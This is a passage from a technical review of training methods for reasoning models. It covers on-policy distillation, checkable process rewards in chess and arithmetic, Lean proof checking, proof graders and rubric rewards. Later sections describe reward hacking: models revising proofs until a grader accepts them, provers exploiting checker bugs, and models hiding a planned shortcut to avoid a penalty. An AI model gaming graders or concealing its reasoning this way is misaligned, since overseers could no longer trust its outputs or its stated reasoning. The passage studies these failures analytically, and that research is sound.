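SFT on a teacher's solutions minimizes the divergence in the other direction, KL(T ‖ S), called the forward KL. If the teacher solves half its counting problems with overlaps and half with last digits, while the student uses overlaps 99% of the time, the reverse KL for that choice is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. Forward KL mainly penalizes a student for leaving out things the teacher does, and reverse KL for doing things the teacher doesn't. Reverse KL therefore suits a small student that can't copy everything, but it can narrow the range of solutions, which matters if RL comes next. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), forward KL on the student's own responses gave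 higher scores at most checkpoints and kept token choices more varied.

### From small translation models to Qwen3

The method is older than today's reasoning models. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) proposed generalized knowledge distillation, which lets developers choose the divergence and the share of training text that the student writes. They tested it on summarization, translation and grade-school mathematics, with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and students of 77 to 800 million parameters. In mathematics, training only on the student's own solutions worked better than training on fixed solutions or a mixture of the two. The best divergence depended on the task. The models were weak by current standards, and the teacher solved only 27.9% of the mathematics problems.

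*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, made the case for training reasoning models with on-policy distillation. The Qwen team first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the outputs of larger models, then continued training from that checkpoint with either RL or on-policy distillation.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
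| SFT on teachers' outputs | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | not given |
| Then RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than RL on every benchmark with a tenth of the compute. The Qwen team also points out that distillation raised pass@64 on both AIME sets while RL did not, but the gain was one extra problem in each set of 30.

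Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result in October 2025. Its student, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 examples and 70% after about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. The Lab estimated that reaching 70% with more SFT would have taken about 2 million examples and 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether the teacher's solutions already existed. It extrapolated that estimate from a trend, and took its RL figure for the comparison from the Qwen report.

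A second experiment compared the methods more directly. The Lab trained the base model with RL for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy caught up with the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, using 50 to 100 times less compute. It approximately matched the teacher even when all 5,120 of its training attempts were at a single problem.

These savings don't include the compute used to train the teacher. In the second experiment, the 70 steps of RL had to come before distillation. The Lab's explanation is that most of the compute in RL goes to searching for good strategies, and that passing on a strategy takes much less than finding it. So these results show that distillation is a very efficient way to copy strategies found through RL, but not that developers can do without RL.

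### Merging specialists

*DeepSeek-V4*, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, *Motif 3* and *Beam Model Technical Report* (all 2026) describe how developers merge specialist models by on-policy distillation.

| Report | Teachers | How the student learns from them |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | An expert for each area, such as mathematics, coding or agent tasks, trained with SFT and then GRPO | Reverse KL |
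| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | Specialists trained with SFT, then RL with verifiable rewards | Teacher's full distribution at each token |
| *Motif 3* | Seven specialists, six of them trained with GRPO | Teacher's probability for the student's token only |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | One expert for reasoning and agent tasks, one for helpfulness and safety | Teacher's full distribution at each token |

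The teacher for each problem is the specialist in the problem's area. In Solar Open 2 and Motif 3, the merging stage doesn't use answer checks, so outcome rewards affect the final model only through its teachers. *MOPD* (2026) describes the alternatives as mixing all the areas in one RL run or training on them one after another, as Amazon did with Rufus-Air.

It is less clear how much the teachers' own training matters. *Train4Merge* (2026) compared specialist teachers trained from the same starting model with either RL or SFT. Students of the RL teachers averaged 60.0% over three areas and students of the SFT teachers averaged 59.0%, a small difference.

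### A model as its own teacher

The teacher doesn't have to be a different model. In on-policy self-distillation, as *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) defines it, one model plays both parts with different prompts. The student gets only the problem x. The teacher also gets some useful text c, which could be a reference solution or the error message from a failed program. At each position, training minimizes

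KL(S(· | x, y so far) ‖ T(· | c, x, y so far))

which is the form given in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026). In the counting problem, a model that gives "+" a probability of 0.3 might give it 0.9 with the reference solution in its prompt. Training then moves the model toward writing "+" without the reference. Piao and Park's method makes a similar comparison, but only to adjust the credit from an outcome reward.

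This depends on the model being able to use the extra text. Unlike an outside teacher, this teacher has the answer in its prompt, so it may give a high probability to jumping straight to 40, which the student can't justify from the problem alone.

An earlier version of the model can also serve as the teacher, without any extra text. Thinking Machines Lab tested this on a problem that often follows SFT, where a model learns something new but gets worse at things it could already do. The lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own internal documents, then measured what the model knew about them and how well it still followed instructions.

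| Model | Questions about the documents (%) | IF-Eval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After SFT on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After SFT on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then distillation from the original | 41 | 83 |

The Lab had generated the chat examples with the original model, but no proportion of them fully preserved instruction-following. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model answered general chat prompts and the original Qwen3-8B scored each token of its answers. This restored most of the lost instruction-following ability. Scores on the documents also rose, although the prompts were unrelated to the documents.

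SFT on a model's own outputs was a poor substitute for on-policy distillation. When the Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on responses sampled from the same model, instruction-following got worse at every practical learning rate. The Lab suggests that this happens because each batch differs slightly, by chance, from the model's true distribution. The first update therefore changes the model a little, and the saved responses are off-policy from then on. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps writing new responses and the teacher stays fixed, so these errors don't build up in the same way.

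*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) mentions a similar use in Nemotron 3 Ultra, where an earlier checkpoint of the student is the teacher for areas that no specialist covers.

### When the teacher is a poor guide

A teacher's probabilities measure how closely a solution resembles what the teacher would write. Sometimes this is better than checking the answer. In the solution with 45 and 15, a competent teacher would probably give "45" a very low probability, so the miscount would get a penalty even though the final answer, 40, is correct. But a teacher that always corrects for overlaps would also penalize the last-digit method, which is sound.

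Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the teacher would be likely to behave the same way. This does protect against gaming the teacher's preferences, but only against that, and those preferences may have little to do with solving the problem. He and Li compared the teacher's preferences with the sampled values of steps in their 30,000-step experiment. The correlation between a step's value and how strongly the teacher favored its tokens was only 0.11 in failed solutions and −0.09 in successful ones. Averaging over a whole step may hide a single bad token like "=", but these correlations are very weak for a signal that is supposed to identify good steps.

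The teacher may also be unreliable on text it would never have written, which is the reverse of the problem with SFT, where the student trains on the teacher's text. If the student has made a mistake and built three paragraphs on it, the teacher may favor a continuation in the same vein. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) argues that the quality of supervision decays along a student's trajectory for this kind of reason. That would make the method less useful for the long solutions where outcome rewards are also weakest.

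A higher-scoring model isn't necessarily a better teacher. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the teacher and student need compatible reasoning patterns, and the teacher has to offer something the student hasn't seen in training. The need for compatibility may be one reason developers usually start with SFT on a teacher's solutions, which brings the student's writing closer to the teacher's.

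Finally, a fixed teacher may limit how good the student can get. Once the student's distribution matches the teacher's, the student has nothing left to learn from it. In the Qwen comparison, the student reached 74.4% on AIME 2024, while the two possible teachers scored 81.4% and 85.7%. The limit isn't strict, since the students of RL-trained specialists in Train4Merge gained more than their teachers had. But going well beyond a teacher probably requires another source of feedback. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), ordinary on-policy distillation collapsed partway through training on a logic puzzle and never matched its teacher, while the paper's modified version surpassed the teacher.

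### Choosing between the teacher and the reward

Agarwal and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 adding an RL reward to the distillation objective. The researchers He and Li ask whether a student should follow the reward or the teacher at a given step. Their measure, Expected Reasoning-Step Return (ERSR), puts the student's step and the teacher's on the same scale. From the same point in a solution, the student continues either from its own next step or from one the teacher wrote in its place, and writes the rest itself. The step's advantage is calculated from sampled continuations.

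| Student's original solution | Average advantage of the student's step | Average advantage of the teacher's step |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | +0.032 | +0.007 |
| Failed | −0.021 | +0.064 |

He and Li conclude that a student should reinforce its own steps when it succeeds and learn from the teacher when it fails. But the student's column is less informative than it looks. The student's advantage is 0 by definition when averaged over everything it might write next. Successful solutions are those in which the steps happened to go well, so their average advantage must be at least 0, and the average for failed solutions can't be above 0. The +0.064 is more informative because it shows that on failed attempts, a teacher's step beats the student's typical next step. That advantage depends on the teacher, and was only +0.022 with the weaker Qwen3-4B.

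Their training method, R²OPL, follows this rule. Before a final scaling, each token gets the credit

- 10 × (1 + 0.25 × ΔP) if the solution's answer is right
- 0.1 × (log T − log S) × (1 − 0.5 × ΔP) if it is wrong

where ΔP is the change that the token's step makes in the probability the student gives to the known right answer. This is the cheap substitute for sampling that He and Li had found to be weakly correlated with a step's value. The method then multiplies all the credits by the share of wrong answers in the group. If every rollout fails, the student still learns from the teacher, whereas GRPO would learn nothing. If every rollout succeeds, the multiplier is 0.

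The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and logic.

| Student | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | On-policy distillation (%) | R²OPL (%) | Teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.8 | 50.5 | 54.0 | 59.4 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 53.5 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 63.1 | 84.3 |

R²OPL also beat the other combinations of rewards and distillation that He and Li tried, by at least 2.8 points. With Qwen3-4B, the student slightly outscored its teacher, which has the same number of parameters. Plain distillation ran for only 100 steps and R²OPL for up to 500, so comparing them may not be entirely fair.

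The adjustment for individual steps added little to the average score. Without it, Qwen3-1.7B still averaged 58.8%, though it took twice as many training steps to reach its best score. Removing the teacher's feedback on failed solutions lowered the average to 50.0%, and removing the scaling by difficulty lowered it to 53.4%. So most of the gain comes from choosing which whole solutions to reinforce and which to correct, and how strongly.

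That decision again depends on the final answer. The solution with 45 and 15 ends in 40, so R²OPL reinforces it and doesn't use the teacher's probabilities, which might have exposed the miscounts. The second miscount makes the right answer more likely, so it could get more credit than an ordinary step.

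## Rewarding intermediate claims that can be checked

A teacher's probabilities and a similarity score both compare the model's text with what another author would write, whereas a program can check a claim in that text against a fact. For example, a program that counts the multiples of 2 from 1 to 100 finds 50, so a solution that claims there are 45 contains an error, regardless of its wording or final answer.

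Rewarding intermediate claims requires a way to find them in a model's reasoning and something to compare them with. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a method that provides both, which they call verifiable process supervision (VPS). They tested it mainly on chess, where a strong engine can evaluate any position.

### Claims about chess positions

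The model sees a chess position and its legal moves and has to name the best move. Training starts with SFT on 10,000 synthetic analyses that software assembled from evaluations by the engine Stockfish. Each analysis goes through three candidate moves in fixed wording. For each move, it covers what the move captures, whether it gives check or forces mate, who is ahead and by how much, the likely continuation, and the chance of winning. The main purpose of SFT here is to teach the model where to put each claim, so that simple text-matching rules can extract it later.

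RL then uses positions from 50,000 chess puzzles and the reward

R = R_format + R_move + λ × Σₖ wₖ × rₖ

R_move is a small separate network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move, and λ is 1. Each rₖ scores one of seven kinds of claim from 0 to 1. A stated win rate gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure, and the credit falls linearly to 0 at a difference of 10 points. If the engine gives 87% and the model writes 82%, the claim gets 1 − 4.9/9.9, or about 0.51. A missing claim gets 0. The consistency score depends on whether the model chose the move to which it had given the highest win rate, and doesn't use the engine.

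The weights wₖ shift toward the claims the model gets most wrong. Each weight is proportional to e^((1 − μₖ)/T), where μₖ is the model's recent average score on that kind of claim and T is usually 1. A claim with an average of 0.2 gets about twice the weight of one with an average of 0.9. The model soon learned to recognize checks, so the weight on that claim fell from one-seventh to the minimum of 5%. The weight on predicting the continuation, the hardest task, rose to 24%.

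| Model | Training | Best move chosen (%) | Win-rate error (points) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | SFT only | 21.2 | 31.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT, then outcome-only RL | 53.4 | 45.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | VPS | 53.6 | 21.8 | 97.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT only | 21.5 | 34.6 | 97.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT, then outcome-only RL | 54.1 | 73.2 | 31.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | VPS | 54.5 | 28.6 | 98.5 |

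Outcome-only RL more than doubled how often the model chose the best move but made its written analysis much worse. VPS led to equally good moves and improved the analysis.

The paper's headline percentages are all relative to the SFT-only model. Outcome-only RL raised the win-rate error by "up to 112%" (from 34.6 to 73.2 points for Llama) and cut consistency by "up to 69%" (68% when calculated from the table). VPS cut the error by "up to 30%" (from 31.0 to 21.8 points for Qwen). Relative to outcome-only RL, VPS cut the error by 52% for Qwen and 61% for Llama.

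Kim and colleagues count a missing win rate as an error of 100 points, so these errors include omissions. After outcome-only RL, whose reward didn't cover win rates, the models often left them out or gave nearly the same one to every move. Omitting 59% of win rates would explain the Llama model's whole increase in error if the ones it still stated were as accurate as after SFT. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the error reached 100 points and consistency reached 0, so that model had probably stopped stating win rates altogether. It still chose the best move 54.6% of the time, evidently without needing to state them.

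VPS also left a large average error of 22 points, more than twice the distance at which a claim stops earning credit. Starting from SFT on a million positions instead of 10,000 reduced the error to 18.7 points with shifting weights and 22.0 with fixed weights. After the smaller SFT run, shifting the weights made only a modest difference.

### Checking arithmetic

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on grade-school problems with Qwen3-0.6B. They rewarded the model for writing true equations and for giving the answer its reasoning led to.

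| Training | Correct answers (%) | True equations (%) | Answer matches reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 44.6 | 63.8 | 82.1 |
| SFT, then outcome-only RL | 76.0 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| VPS | 76.3 | 90.5 | 88.9 |

Outcome-only RL improved the arithmetic by two points in this table, although according to the abstract it made the arithmetic worse. Arithmetic did get worse for the base version of the model, falling from 66.9% to 61.8%. The match between answer and reasoning fell in both cases.

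These checks are much narrower than the chess ones. The solution with two miscounts and the one that forgets the overlap would both pass, because 100 − 45 − 15 = 40 and 100 − 50 − 20 = 30 are both correct arithmetic. An arithmetic checker can't detect that 45 is the wrong number to subtract, and a word problem has no equivalent of the chess engine to catch the error.

Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) apply similar checks to agents in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*. Their programs test equations, compare citations with the retrieved text, and rerun tests on successive versions of code. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a passed check establishes only the property it tests. But the checks can distinguish between rollouts that all end in the right answer, which give ordinary GRPO no training signal. On HotpotQA, whose questions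 require facts from several documents, Qwen3.5-4B scored 60.2% with the checks and 57.7% with ordinary GRPO.

### How much weight to give the steps

In July 2026, Palandye and colleagues used GRPO to train the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with five different mixtures of step and answer rewards. Their step reward is the share of the model's steps whose calculated values match the dataset's reference solution. They penalize solutions with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. They measured accuracy on 1,319 questions but examined the reasoning on only 45, and for only some of the mixtures.

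| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Correct answers (%) | Valid reasoning (%) | Average difference in length from reference (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7 | 22 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1 | 60 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4 | not given | not given |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3 | not given | not given |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8 | 40 | 3.6 |

Rewarding only the steps produced the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning. The model wrote long solutions that repeated steps or digressed before returning to the right calculation, and it often contradicted itself. This conflicts with the abstract, which reports that this reward produced more valid steps and solutions closer in length to the reference. Giving the answer a tenth of the reward's weight lowered accuracy by 2.6 points but raised the number of valid solutions from about 10 to 27 out of 45.

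Each result comes from a single training run, so the low score for the mixture with 10% on steps may be due to chance. In the small sample, 64% of the model's steps matched the reference after training on the step reward alone, down from 79% before any training, even though the reward was supposed to increase this share. The reward also measures whether a step agrees with one reference solution, not whether it is true. In the counting problem, the last-digit line 4 × 10 = 40 would match only the reference's final value.

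### Proofs that a program checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a proof consists of commands called tactics. Each tactic turns the current goal into simpler ones, and Lean reports an error if the tactic doesn't apply. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the finished proof only if every inference follows. A proof that relies on a miscount can't pass by luck, because it would first have to prove the false count.

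Most RL with Lean uses only Lean's verdict on the whole proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) also uses its verdicts on individual tactics. Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and all later ones score −0.1. The method subtracts the group's success rate from each score and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token, which names the kind of move.

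If two of eight proofs succeed, the extra credit is +0.75 for tactics in successful proofs, −0.30 for sound tactics in failed proofs and −0.35 for faulty tactics. Although Lean reliably identifies the faulty tactic, its penalty is only 0.05 larger than the penalty for the sound tactics before it.

This may be one reason the gains are small. On MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, the model STP-Lean solved 57.1% with 32 attempts per problem after RL with tactic scores, compared with 55.7% after outcome-only RL. On the undergraduate problems of ProofNet, the figures were 18.6% and 17.4%, but with 64 attempts both methods solved 19.0%. For a second model, the gains were between 0.4 and 1.0 points. Training on the tactic scores without the usual GRPO advantage left STP-Lean at 56.8% on MiniF2F with 64 attempts, almost the same as before training. A tactic that Lean confirms is legal may still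 bring the proof no closer to its goal.

### Does the formal statement mean the same thing?

The kernel checks a proof of whatever statement it receives. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. In the correct version, there is some point x where the function's value is at least as large as its value at every other point y. If a translator swaps the order of the quantifiers, the statement becomes "for every y, there is some x where the value is at least as large." Choosing x = y proves this immediately, and Lean accepts the proof.

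Such defects are common even in published tests. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which were mechanically confirmed, for example by a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Some defects come from Lean's conventions, such as 2 − 3 equaling 0 for natural numbers. The software around the kernel can fail too. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug that let an incomplete proof appear finished.

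Developers can close some of these gaps. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), a separate agent writes the theorem statement, the prover can't edit it, and a checker rejects any proof that uses unapproved axioms. These rules stop the prover from choosing an easier theorem, but the separate agent can still write the wrong one. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used open models to translate problems into Lean statements and found that Lean accepted two different answers for 5.4% of them, although each problem had only one.

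Checking ordinary written reasoning with Lean requires translating every step into Lean, and translation seems less reliable for incorrect steps. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts found that the translation was unfaithful for 18 of students' 1,038 correct steps and 22 of their 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the translator had fixed a small mistake because Lean wouldn't otherwise accept the statement. A reward based on such a translation would credit the mistake.

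A strong prover can also bypass a mistake by proving the final answer directly. In the counting problem, it could prove that the answer is 40 without checking the claims of 45 and 15. To address this, *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a proof into small transitions and selects the suspicious ones for checking. It uses a Lean result only if a language model judges that the translation into Lean kept the original assumptions and conclusion. On 350 olympiad problems, this method located the first error, or correctly reported none, 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% when the same underlying model judged the proofs directly. The paper uses the method to evaluate proofs, not to train a model, and the final check is again a language model's judgment.

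### Graders for written proofs

A grader that reads the whole proof avoids translation. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained one on proofs that experts had scored 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal errors. The grader writes a critique and a score s′, and receives a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score.

That reward has the same weakness as checking only a final answer. A grader could correctly give a bad proof 0 but justify the score with made-up flaws. DeepSeek trained a second grader to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's score. The second grader's average score for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first grader's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before.

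The model that writes proofs also has to assess its own work. Apart from a format check, its reward is

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its critique)

A model that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it assesses the proof accurately and argues the assessment well, but 0 if it claims the proof is perfect. A correct proof that the model recognizes as correct can earn 1. Human experts judged that DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), using a large search in which it checked each candidate proof 64 times. It also scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

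Such a grader can accept any valid method without a reference solution, but its verdicts aren't guaranteed to be correct, as Lean's are. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a similar reward, without the self-assessment, for one of the three Nemotron models in its system. The system scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one above the gold-medal threshold. Its own graders and a jury of models from three other companies had both predicted about 32. Both gave too much credit on Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point on each.

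Requiring more agreement reduces false acceptances but rejects many good proofs. Moshkov and colleagues tested several rules on 300 mostly difficult cases, treating the outside jury's verdict as correct.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted (%) | Correct proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 judgments by the original model | 31.6 | 22.8 |
| 12 of 16 judgments by the two specialist models | 25.4 | 30.9 |
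| 14 of 16 by the specialists | 17.0 | 59.4 |
| All 16 by the specialists | 1.1 | 81.3 |

In a search, rejecting a correct proof mostly causes delay, because the system keeps the proof and can submit it later. Used as an RL reward, the strictest rule would give no credit to four-fifths of these correct proofs. Even that rule accepted a proof that a counterexample refutes. All three Nemotron models had given that proof full marks in all 24 of their judgments, so more judgments from them would be unlikely to expose the error.

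*QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small proof-writing model, uses a different standard to choose its grader. It compares the advantages computed from each candidate's scores with those from a reference grader, because GRPO uses only the score differences within a group. A grader that takes the same amount off every proof therefore does no harm by this measure. A 20-billion-parameter model did about as well as the alternatives and was much cheaper. Giving the grader a reference solution as well as a marking scheme made it slightly worse.

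### Marking against a rubric

Rubrics can also help on problems that have a final answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied solutions in which the right answer suddenly appears without a valid derivation. When the model had to answer these problems without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of them, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of unsound solution. The model may therefore have memorized some answers during earlier training.

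Their reward model scores the whole solution against a rubric specific to that problem. RL with this reward reduced the sudden jumps by 71%. On AIME 2024, the model trained this way produced at least one sound, correct solution in 1,024 attempts for 62.6% of problems, compared with 26.7% under outcome-only RL. For another 21.3% of problems, it reached the right answer but never with a sound solution.

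A rubric for the counting problem might require correct counts and a correction for the overlap. That would catch the miscounts and the forgotten 10, but a solution that used the last-digit method might lose points. Scores from proof graders and rubrics depend on the reasoning, but each solution still gets a single score, so the credit remains noisy.

### What rewarded reasoning is worth as evidence

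Rewarding reasoning for how it reads can teach a model to write text that scores well, which makes the text weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes this to reward models evaluating only the text, not the computation behind it.

The risk should be smaller when the reward is based on checking facts. The engine's win rate for a move is the same however the model describes it, so better phrasing doesn't increase the reward. A model can still learn to state only the claims that the checker covers, but those claims must be true to get full credit.

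Judgments of style can't be checked this way. Kim and colleagues trained another chess model with GPT-4o-mini grading its reasoning for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The model began to reason in an informal, thinking-out-loud style, which GPT-4o-mini may have graded as careful reasoning. On a five-point scale, two other judges gave its reasoning 2.2 and 2.6, compared with 3.4 and 3.5 for VPS.

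Proof graders fall somewhere in between, because the reward depends on the grader's judgment but the proof's validity does not. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a model revising proofs in response to a grader until they looked right to that grader but were still wrong. This happened without training, but RL against a fixed grader could plausibly have the same effect. Hacking learned step scores is a cruder case of this problem.

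Judgments of intent are even harder to check. If a grader penalizes a model for writing that it plans to take a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. The text may look the same either way, and the grader has no independent way to check the motive.

A model's reasoning may contain true claims that its answer doesn't depend on. Kim and colleagues tested this by changing the order of the win rates in the finished reasoning. The final move changed in 94% of positions after VPS and in 42% after outcome-only RL. VPS had directly rewarded choosing the move with the highest stated win rate, so some of this dependence comes from that reward. This dependence makes the stated win rates more informative about the choice, but it doesn't rule out other influences that the model never wrote down.

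Yu and colleagues at Stanford directly rewarded models for depending on their reasoning, and that dependence increased. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports no such increase with a similar reward. A model could raise that reward by learning to depend on having a reasoning section, whatever the section contained.
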